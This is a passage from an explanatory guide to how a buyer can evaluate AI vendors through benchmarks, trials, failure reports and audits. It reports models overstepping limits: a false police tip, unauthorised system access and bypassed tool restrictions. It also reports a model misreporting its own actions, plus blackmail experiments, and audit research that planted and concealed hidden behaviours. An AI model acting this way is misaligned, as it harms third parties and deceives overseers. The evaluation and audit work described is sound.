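Supporters of measured performance can fairly answer that the network accurately predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who dies under normal care. Nobody had tested whether it could predict who needs care. This means a performance figure is useful to a buyer only if it was measured on the task the buyer has in mind, and most published figures were measured on other tasks.

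### What a benchmark score measures

SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard benchmark for programming, has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and writes a change. Hidden tests then check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken. A task counts as solved only if the change passes all the tests, and the model's score is the share of tasks it solves.

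OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to stop too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons.

The first is that many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In another, the tests check three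 repairs although the description asks for one.

Those flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all impossible to solve fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, only three points above the best model's score.

The second reason is that models had been trained on the answers. The projects are public, and developers train on public code. OpenAI used one of its models to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced details of some of them. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced wording from the description and the exact lines of the fix. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. This doesn't prove that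 the rise came from memorization, but a buyer who looked only at the scores could not have ruled it out.

Buyers cannot correct for this themselves. They would need to know the train-test overlap, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed it.

A score also depends on the software and settings used to run the model. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself, using the 484 tasks that work on its machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and try again. A better scaffold can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. Developers can also report a score from a model that reasoned at length on every task, while the product a customer buys uses a setting that makes it reason less.

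Benchmarks still have some value. A model that scores 30% where its rivals score 80% is probably worse at programming. But the insurer would be choosing between two vendors whose models may differ by a few points on a test of something else, and it could learn almost nothing from so small a gap about how the models would perform on appeal letters.

### What an average hides

An average can mislead even when the test closely resembles the real task. An NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), said that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong before the US midterms in November. Much of the evidence came from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which commissioned tests of seven AI services. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they were testing what people actually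 type.

In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, breaks that figure down, and the breakdown is much more useful to a buyer than the average:

- Claude was wrong or out of date in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten.
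- The errors in 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The other errors were less serious.
- In Spanish, 32% of voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer. The figure for the same questions in English was 14%.

An insurer that writes to members in Spanish would want to see the equivalent of that last figure before signing a contract. It would also want severe errors counted separately. A clumsy sentence and a wrong deadline for an outside review are each one mistake, but the wrong deadline could cause a member to miss her last chance to appeal.

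### Testing the product that people will use

Anthropic disputed the figures for Claude. The researchers had done part of their work through an API, the interface programmers use to connect their own software to a model. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found them comparable. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, reports both statements. The nonprofit's comparison was internal, and Anthropic said only that the safeguards "may" have been off, so nobody has shown that the interface affected the results.

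There are good reasons to expect such differences, though. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently changed the default instructions on its Claude.ai website to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice. A company that connects to the model through the API writes its own instructions, so it can't count on that improvement. Answers also depend on web search. Anthropic explains that Claude does not automatically know about events after its training, such as new candidates, but can look them up if search is switched on. The company used more than 600 versions of questions about the midterms to test whether Claude searched when it should. Results from tests with search off do not apply to people who have it on, or vice versa.

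In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers and others tested five models through their developer interfaces and rated half the answers inaccurate. The organisers wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbots on the web.

For the insurer, the mistake would probably run the other way. An employee might paste ten old appeals into a public chatbot, like the results, and recommend the vendor whose product uses the same model. But the product would come with the integrator's instructions, filters and method of finding policy clauses, and the employee would have tested none of these. (The employee would also have pasted medical details into a public website.)

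Tests that use a single prompt can miss failures too. NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five at first declined to recommend any. When the reporters added that the user was in a hurry, or asked again, four of the five produced lists of candidates within two or three prompts. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to estimate how often voters get such lists, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether a rule holds under mild pressure. The insurer's reviewers will apply that kind of pressure every day, asking for a second draft or a firmer one when they are short of time, so the trial should include those requests.

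### Do capable models come from open companies?

The 2025 Index gives little reason to expect that the vendors with the best models will also be the most open, so the insurer can't count on getting openness by choosing on capability alone. The Index placed Anthropic and xAI at the technical frontier. The table compares them with IBM and Writer, which reported spending far less on their models than leading developers are generally thought to spend. Each percentage is the share of the Index's points for a topic that the company earned.

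| Company and model | Sign of capability or scale | Overall score | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | At the technical frontier | 46 | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | At the technical frontier | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Cost about $10 million (for a Granite 3 model) | 95 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | Cost about $7–8 million | 72 | 40% | 40% | 86% |

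Anthropic and xAI are the most informative pair to compare. Both had frontier models, and the Index team wrote both companies' reports, so the gap in their scores isn't due to one company putting more effort into its answers. A buyer who knew only that both models were excellent could not have guessed that one company had published results on risks and safeguards while the other had earned no points for either.

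Wan and colleagues also report that, across the whole group, the models thought to have used the most computing power belong to the developers that disclose the least about it. Developers can also release models before documenting them. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta never released a technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers took the matter up. Buyers who chose Gemini 2.5 on its early test scores did so before seeing its model card.

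This comparison is coarse because "at the technical frontier" is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement. A finer one would rank the same models on a single capability index from mid-2025 and calculate how closely the two rankings agree. Even that would settle little, because there are only 12 companies once Midjourney, which makes images, is left out. With so few, chance alone produces a rank correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about one time in ten. A capability ranking from late 2026 would not be a suitable comparison for these scores, because it would cover different models.

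The Index also doesn't fully measure auditability. Alibaba earned no points on risks, yet anyone can download its Qwen 3 model and test it for them. Nor does a high score show that a vendor's models are explainable. But the comparison does show that the insurer has to assess capability and openness separately.

### How a buyer can run its own test

The insurer's own trial avoids most of the problems with benchmarks. Its old appeals are private, so neither model is likely to have trained on them, and they are examples of the work the insurer wants done. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from SWE-bench Verified and now puts more effort into tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers mark. Using ordinary files in an ordinary product also helps because some models behave differently when they detect a test, and these files give them few clues that they are in one.

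The insurer should write down what counts as a failure before anyone sees a letter. It might count a failure as severe if the letter gives a reason that the reviewer did not give, cites a clause that is not in the member's policy, or gets a deadline wrong, and treat all others as minor. The definition has to allow for good letters that are worded differently. A marker who expects the wording of last year's letter would repeat the mistake in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests failed correct repairs for using a different name from the one in the tests.

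The insurer could then draw 300 appeals at random from the past year, remove the names, and have both products draft a letter for each. It should add a separate set of difficult files to help find out how letters go wrong, such as files with very short reviewer's notes, two overlapping exclusions, or a member who reads only Spanish. It should keep the two sets of results separate because the random set estimates how often letters will go wrong in normal use, and adding extra hard cases would distort that estimate.

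Both vendors should supply the exact product they intend to sell, on the host they intend to use, with the same instructions, filters and settings. The insurer should record the version of each, because the results will apply only to the versions tested. If a vendor offers to tune its product after seeing the first results, the insurer can agree, but it then needs a new set of appeals, because the vendor could tune the product to the ones already used.

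The same file can produce a good letter on one run and a bad one on the next, so each file needs several runs. OpenAI used 64 attempts per task in its review, which would be excessive here, but five would reveal the worst variation. The insurer should decide in advance that the first run counts towards the failure rate, since a member receives only one letter. The other four show how stable the product is. If one of the five letters contains an invented exclusion, the first run will probably miss it.

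The people who mark the letters should not know which vendor's product wrote them. It also helps to mix in the letters that the insurer's own staff wrote for the same 300 appeals, in the same typeface and layout. These provide the baseline Sweeney asks for, and may show that staff make more mistakes than the insurer expected. If staff letters give a wrong reason 3% of the time, a product that does so 1% of the time is an improvement, but without the baseline the insurer might reject it for being imperfect.

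Two people should mark each letter independently and discuss any disagreement. A language model can check that every cited clause exists, but the markers should make the final decision, since Young's results varied greatly with the judging method. The organiser can also include 20 letters with deliberate errors to see how many the markers catch.

All this is manageable but requires considerable work. Reading three sets of 300 letters twice, at ten minutes per letter each time, takes 300 hours, not counting the repeat runs or the hard cases.

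A trial on old files measures the product's drafts, not the letters staff send. Busy reviewers may catch most of the product's errors, or they may come to trust it and stop checking. A short live trial, with a second person checking every letter before it goes out, would show which happens. Sweeney warns that small flaws can go unnoticed in a controlled pilot and multiply once a company relies on the product everywhere, so the insurer should keep checking a sample of letters after the trial. It should also keep its test files and rerun them after every update, which is one reason to secure a right to test in the contract.

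### What 300 clean letters prove

Suppose one product gets through all 300 random appeals without a severe failure. It would be wrong to conclude that its failure rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, each letter would have a 99% chance of being sound, and the chance of 300 sound letters in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

A product that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 test cases without a failure less than one time in 20. A buyer who sees no failures in 300 cases can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failure-free cases approximates this limit: 3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

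The table gives the number of letters, all clean, that it takes to rule out other rates with the same confidence.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean letters needed | Faulty letters a year at that rate, out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2 |

A perfect result on 300 letters is therefore compatible with nearly 200 faulty letters a year. One failure raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, two raise it to 2.1%, and three to 2.6%.

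The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Running 100 appeals three times each does not give 300 independent cases, because a file the model gets wrong once is likely to go wrong again. The limit applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. If 15 of the 300 letters were in Spanish and all 15 were clean, the failure rate in Spanish could still be as high as 18%. The limit also depends on the markers noticing failures. If they caught only 16 of the 20 planted errors, they may be missing about a fifth of the real ones, which would raise the limit from 1% to roughly 1.25%. Any change to the model or its instructions requires a new test.

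Small trials are also better at rejecting a bad product than at choosing between two good ones. Suppose one vendor's product fails on three of the 300 appeals and the other's fails on nine different ones. If the two products were equally reliable, a split at least that uneven would happen about 15% of the time, so the insurer should give the first product only a slight preference and base its decision on other evidence. With two failures against ten, the figure falls to about 4%, and the insurer could be fairly confident that the first product is better.

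The method is weakest on rare, severe errors. To rule out a failure that happens once in 10,000 letters, the insurer would need to check about 30,000 letters and find no failures. That is a year and a half of its correspondence, and no buyer will run that trial. A vendor with dozens of insurance customers may already have seen the error many times, but the insurer would have to rely on the vendor to mention it.

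## Whether vendors report the failures they know of

A vendor's experience with its other customers helps the insurer only if the vendor writes down what went wrong and passes it on. Customers often get only a warning such as "may produce inaccurate information". That is true of every language model, so it doesn't help the insurer choose between two of them or decide which letters to check by hand.

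### What a useful failure report contains

A buyer can act on a report of a known failure mode if it covers seven things:

- the conditions that bring the failure about
- the rate, with both the number of failures and the number of attempts
- the severity, meaning what happens to the person affected
- how the vendor found it, whether through its own tests, monitoring, a customer or an outsider
- the fix
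- the rate after the fix, measured in the same way
- the exact version of the model or product, and the date

The table shows the vague warning rewritten in this form for a letter-writing product, with invented figures. The last column uses the same form for a real claim about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The claim comes from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which summarises the model's system card.

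| Part | Invented entry for a letter-writing product | OpenAI's claim about GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Reviewer's notes under 50 words, and a policy with two or more exclusions | Simulated tasks drawn from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming tool |
| Rate | Wrong exclusion in 14 of 400 letters (3.5%) | More than 54,000 tasks, but no count of failures |
| Severity | The member may argue against the wrong clause and lose the appeal | "Higher-severity" misaligned behaviour, with no breakdown |
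| How found | A customer complained, and the vendor then reviewed old letters | The simulation |
| Fix | The product asks for longer notes before it drafts | Changes to the training data and to the grading used in training |
| Rate after the fix | 2 of 400 (0.5%) | Roughly half as many flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Version and date | Version 4.2, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 3, 2026 |

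With the invented entry, the insurer can estimate its own losses. If 2,000 of its 20,000 letters a year meet those conditions, it should expect about 10 wrong exclusions a year after the fix, compared with 70 before, and it knows which letters to check. (Two failures in 400 are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, so the 10 could be about 30.)

OpenAI's claim of half as many flags is encouraging, but it doesn't include the counts, so nobody could do the same calculation with it. The number of flags could have fallen from ten to five or from 10,000 to 5,000. A buyer who wants the counts has to look for them in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the simulation in about five pages.

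A failure rate also means little without the conditions under which it was measured. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives two very different figures. In a programming test where testers wrote the start of the model's reply and let it continue, the model acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time. Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. These are different behaviours, but a vendor could cover both with a warning that the model "may take unintended actions", and a salesperson could quote whichever figure helped the sale.

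The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one per 47,000 records. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found the same three plus a fourth it already knew about, a rate of one per 120 million. The incidents look about 2,500 times rarer by the second count, mainly because only 9.2 million of those records showed any sign of internet access. A buyer should ask for the rate among runs in which the failure could have happened.

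### How complete vendors' reports are

Limitations have long been among the weakest parts of model documentation. In a 2024 study of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that card writers most consistently filled in the training section and most often left out limitations, test results and environmental impact. Many of the cards came from small teams or individuals, so the study is weak evidence about large developers with safety departments.

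The 2025 Transparency Index found that large developers seldom publish the results of risk tests or evidence that their safeguards work. Wan and colleagues add that companies often explained too little about their methods for an outsider to interpret or repeat the tests. Several companies also said they had needed safeguards to reduce the risk of biological misuse enough to release their models. If a release depends on a safeguard, buyers have an interest in knowing how often it fails.

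Wan and colleagues also compared Anthropic with OpenAI, the two companies whose failures made the most news in 2026. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, plus others that OpenAI did not. One of the two it missed concerned a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws. So a company can publish more about its model overall and still disclose less about one of the ways it learns of failures.

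*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' own reports with outside evaluations on topics such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and on bias and environmental impact it had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. An insurer worried about letters in Spanish should therefore look for independent research as well as reading the vendor's card.

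Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer knows where its training data came from or how it paid the people who moderated content. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators made them matter. This reflects poorly on vendors' motives, but it also suggests that buyers may get failure reports if they make them a condition of purchase.

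### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude. The model exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool.

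The form sent to Philadelphia police attracted the most attention. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

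The case then became public in stages:

- On July 18 the model submitted the tip. The website treated it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.
- On September 28 Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).
- On October 7 Anthropic told the police, who had known nothing about it.
- On October 9 Anthropic published its report, and the police publicly named their website and criticised the company.

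The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They heard of it after 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic itself knew and nine afterwards. A buyer should treat these as separate problems, since slow detection suggests weak monitoring and slow notification suggests reluctance to admit failures. A vendor's failure reports should give both the date of the failure and the date the vendor discovered it.

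Who told the public also affected what people learned. Anthropic withheld the names of all the organisations involved and limited the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. That is reasonable, but it meant the police had to identify themselves. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", while the police statement in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) stressed that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Both are fair descriptions of a false tip that nobody acted on. A failure report is more useful if it describes the effect and lets the buyer decide how much it matters.

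A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its search of 481 million records found no further cases as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe, so the false tip does not contradict that statement. But the tip was already more than seven weeks old when the September report came out, and a customer could easily have read that report to mean that nothing else had gone wrong. When a vendor says it found nothing serious, the buyer should ask what it found that it considered less serious.

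Customers who let Haiku 4.5 browse the web could learn from the October report that a ban on "destructive" submissions had not stopped the model from sending a form. They could then block all form submissions in software and search their own logs for forms the model had already sent. They could have done this sooner if Anthropic had found the tip sooner. The model's system card could not have described the incident, because Anthropic published it in October 2025, nine months earlier.

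The insurer can base a test on the report, even though its product writes letters and has no reason to submit web forms. Anthropic says that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude gets around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The product might do something similar if the file contains no clause that supports the refusal. The insurer could give it 20 such files and count how often it stops and asks for help. If the vendor is an integrator that builds on Claude, the insurer could also ask which of the October cases the vendor has looked into and what it changed. If the vendor hasn't heard of them, it probably isn't reading Anthropic's reports.

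Anthropic had not finished its fixes when it published. It had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, and it was still changing its training. It could only report a rate after the fixes later, so customers needed to ask for the rate again.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

On September 28, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes its explanation that the model fell short on safety. Customers therefore learned of the problem from a newspaper, although OpenAI had given the Journal an interview.

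*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Yet it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a buyer who judged it only on those abilities would have wanted it.

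Jain's description of the deception is specific enough to test. The insurer could ask its product to check every quoted clause against the policy, then compare the product's claim to have done so with the log. But "higher levels of deception" gives a direction and no rate, so a customer couldn't tell whether the model misreported its actions once in 20 tasks or once in 2,000. Customers needed that number for the models OpenAI was still selling, though not for GPT-6.1 Astra, which nobody outside OpenAI could buy. They could look for the same behaviour in the GPT-6 Astra card, which has a section on deceptive interactions with users, including tests on programming and on a broken search tool. They could also look for signs of improvement in the successor's card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, which has an entry titled "Blocker Deception" and a change log.

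The decision is good evidence about OpenAI's conduct, since withdrawing a more capable model costs money. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The buyer has a narrower version of the same worry, because it learned about a model that failed OpenAI's standard but can't see how close the models that passed came to failing.

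### Why a candid vendor can look worse

Suppose two vendors' products both get 1% of letters wrong. One vendor reviews 10,000 letters, finds about 100 faulty ones and reports them. The other reviews none and has nothing to report. If the insurer compares the vendors by counting the known problems it can find, it will prefer the one that didn't review its letters.

A vendor that searches harder for failures can end up reporting more of them, as Anthropic did. Its first search for break-ins relied on an AI agent and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found the fourth incident when it searched those tests. If it had stopped after the first search, it would have reported three incidents and looked slightly safer.

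Counts from outside testers can mislead in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Without knowing how many times the institute tested each model, a reader can't tell which is more likely to misbehave. Vendors whose models the institute did not test have no count.

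Disclosing failures does bring vendors some rewards. O'Reilly's *Whistle Blowing Models* commends Anthropic for publishing experiments in which Claude threatened to blackmail a user, and supposes that most other AI companies would rather keep such a result quiet. When Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had lacked them, downloads tended to rise, although a detailed card doesn't necessarily disclose failures. Publishing alarming results can even be good publicity. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described an Anthropic experiment in which Claude kept raising a safety concern after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau noted that such constructed scenarios raise questions about company incentives and about what the findings prove, while the lead researcher said they exposed serious gaps in control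 and accountability. For the insurer, a table of the policy clauses a model got wrong is usually more useful than a dramatic result from an invented scenario.

### How to avoid punishing candour

The best way to protect a candid vendor is to test both products for every failure it reports. If one vendor admits that short notes lead to invented exclusions, the insurer can run 50 files with short notes through both products and compare how often each one invents exclusions. The other vendor then gains nothing by staying silent. The test may favour the candid vendor, which has had time to fix the problem.

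Some failures are too rare to test this way. If a vendor doesn't report how often such a failure occurs, the insurer should treat the rate as unknown, not zero. If both products completed the insurer's trial of 300 letters without a failure, each could still fail up to about 1% of the time. A vendor that reports a rate of 0.5% from a large sample has only narrowed that range, so the insurer has no reason to score it lower than a vendor that reported nothing.

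The insurer can also tell vendors, before they answer, how it will use their reports. It might promise not to count a failure against the bid if the vendor has fixed it and measured the failure rate afterwards. It might also offer to keep the details confidential, since vendors that fear bad publicity may disclose more to one customer than to the public. Severe failures that remain unfixed should still count against the bid. If a vendor admits that 5% of its Spanish letters give the wrong deadline and that it has no fix, the insurer shouldn't use the product for Spanish letters.

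The length of a system card is a poor guide to its candour. According to its contents list, the GPT-6 Astra card has 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and about one page on hallucinations, which are false statements that the model presents as fact. That one page is the most relevant part of the card for the insurer. A vendor can also report a result frankly in a long card but interpret it too generously. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card does not justify several of its reassuring claims, including one about the model's inability to hide messages in its reasoning. Buyers should give more weight to the results in a card than to the vendor's descriptions of them.

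A better measure of candour is the share of the errors found by the insurer that the vendor had already disclosed. The insurer would ask for the vendor's list of known failure modes before its trial, then check the list against the errors it found. If the trial found eight kinds of error and six were on the list, that would suggest the vendor had disclosed about three quarters of what an outsider could find, although with only eight cases the true share could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%. An error should count as disclosed only if the list gave conditions specific enough to predict it, because otherwise a vendor could get full marks just by writing "may produce inaccurate information".

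## What audits find, and what they must say they did not cover

The insurer can check a vendor's list of known failures only against the errors it finds in its own trial. An outside auditor may be able to check the list against much more, such as complaints from the vendor's other customers, depending on what the vendor lets it see.

| What the auditor can use | A question the auditor can then answer |
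|---|---|
| Outputs only | On the files tried, how often does a letter cite a clause that isn't in the policy? |
| Outputs with the model's reasoning text | Is there any sign that the model noticed the clause was missing and cited it anyway? |
| A version without safeguards | What would the model do if a filter failed or a user got past it? |
| Weights and internal computations | Does the model have abilities or habits that ordinary prompts don't bring out? |
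| Training data | Had the model already seen the questions in the vendor's tests? |
| Staff and internal records | Do the vendor's published results match what it found privately? |

An auditor can have one kind of access without the others. Anyone can download the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 3 without talking to the company's employees, while METR's 2026 work on Anthropic relied heavily on interviews and internal data.

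Giving auditors a model's reasoning text takes little effort and can change what they can conclude. A model that can't do a task and a model that fails on purpose may give the same wrong answer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident, so its conclusion depended partly on trusting the company.

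### Whether black-box testing is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving auditors deeper access. Three of its 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from such access, but the argument is easy to follow and doesn't depend on who makes it.

A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try. A black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, and will tend to miss failures that only an unusual input triggers, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off). The auditor also can't test the parts of a product separately. If a product declines to cite a clause, the auditor can't tell whether the model declined or a filter blocked the answer, and an insurer using the product would want to know which before the vendor replaced the filter. A developer that knows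 the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

An auditor with access to the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then use that to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether it has harmful abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and released the model. An auditor can use this to decide what to test. If the developer's notes record trouble with overlapping exclusions, for example, the auditor doesn't have to rediscover the problem.

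In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box tests. These tests show how the actual system would behave in practice, work whatever is inside the model, are easy for an auditor to repeat, and carry less risk than deeper access. But the paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

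Black-box testing of the finished product is the right way to answer the insurer's most basic question, which is how often the letters are wrong. A copy of the weights would add little. Deeper access is worth negotiating for when the fault is rare or hidden, or when the question is whether the company is honest.

Developers that fear the theft of their model's weights can let auditors run analyses on the developer's own machines without letting them copy the weights. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, this arrangement permits every technique that full white-box access does, except copying the weights. It takes engineering work to set up, but fear of theft alone does not justify refusing all access to a model's internals.

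### Hunting for hidden behaviour in 56 models

Casper and colleagues listed what auditors could do with each kind of access. Researchers can measure how much the access helps by planting a fault in a model and giving the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a fairly large scale in *AuditBench*.

1. **Planting.** They trained an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, inventing citations, and a secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it.
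2. **Hiding.** They then trained each version not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter method explicitly penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them made 56 models.
3. **Searching.** An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It always had an ordinary chat interface, and usually one extra tool.
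4. **Scoring.** At the end the agent made ten guesses. If another AI model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour, the run counted as a success.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
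| Supplying the first words of the model's reply, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Those three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest (white-box) | 22.3% |

The best results came from black-box tools, which seems to count against Casper and colleagues' argument. White-box tools did help on some of the easier models, which had learned from documents and had milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations.

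The experiment tests only part of the argument for deeper access, though. The white-box tools read or adjusted the model's internal activity. None of them trained the model further, searched for inputs mathematically or gave the agent the original training data, and the agent had no company staff to interview. The agent may also have used its tools poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent could fail even when a tool produced good evidence, because it used the tool too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't draw the right conclusion. A stronger model or a human specialist might do better.

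The winning tools also need more access than "black-box" suggests. They remove the chat format or make the model write the user's lines, which a customer with a chat window can't do. On most finished products, an auditor needs the vendor's permission to do either, so a vendor that gives an auditor the same access as its customers is offering the 35.5% version at best.

The results are weak evidence of how often audits of commercial models succeed. The researchers planted every fault on purpose, whereas a developer's real faults mostly arise by accident, and nobody knows which of the 56 models they most resemble. This matters because the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group but gave little advantage over plain chat on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stricter training against confession. Allowing ten guesses is also lenient, since clients would not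 rehire an auditor that got nine of its ten accusations wrong. All 56 models had something to find, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which has a stake in how much access auditors get, but they released the models and the agent for others to use.

A competent audit can miss a common fault because the auditor was looking for a different one. Petri identified models that gave in to users too readily in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. But for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, Petri succeeded in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for plain chat. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they were not designed to cover every kind of worrying behaviour.

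### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It could make any audit too favourable, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested will pass the audit and then misbehave in real use.

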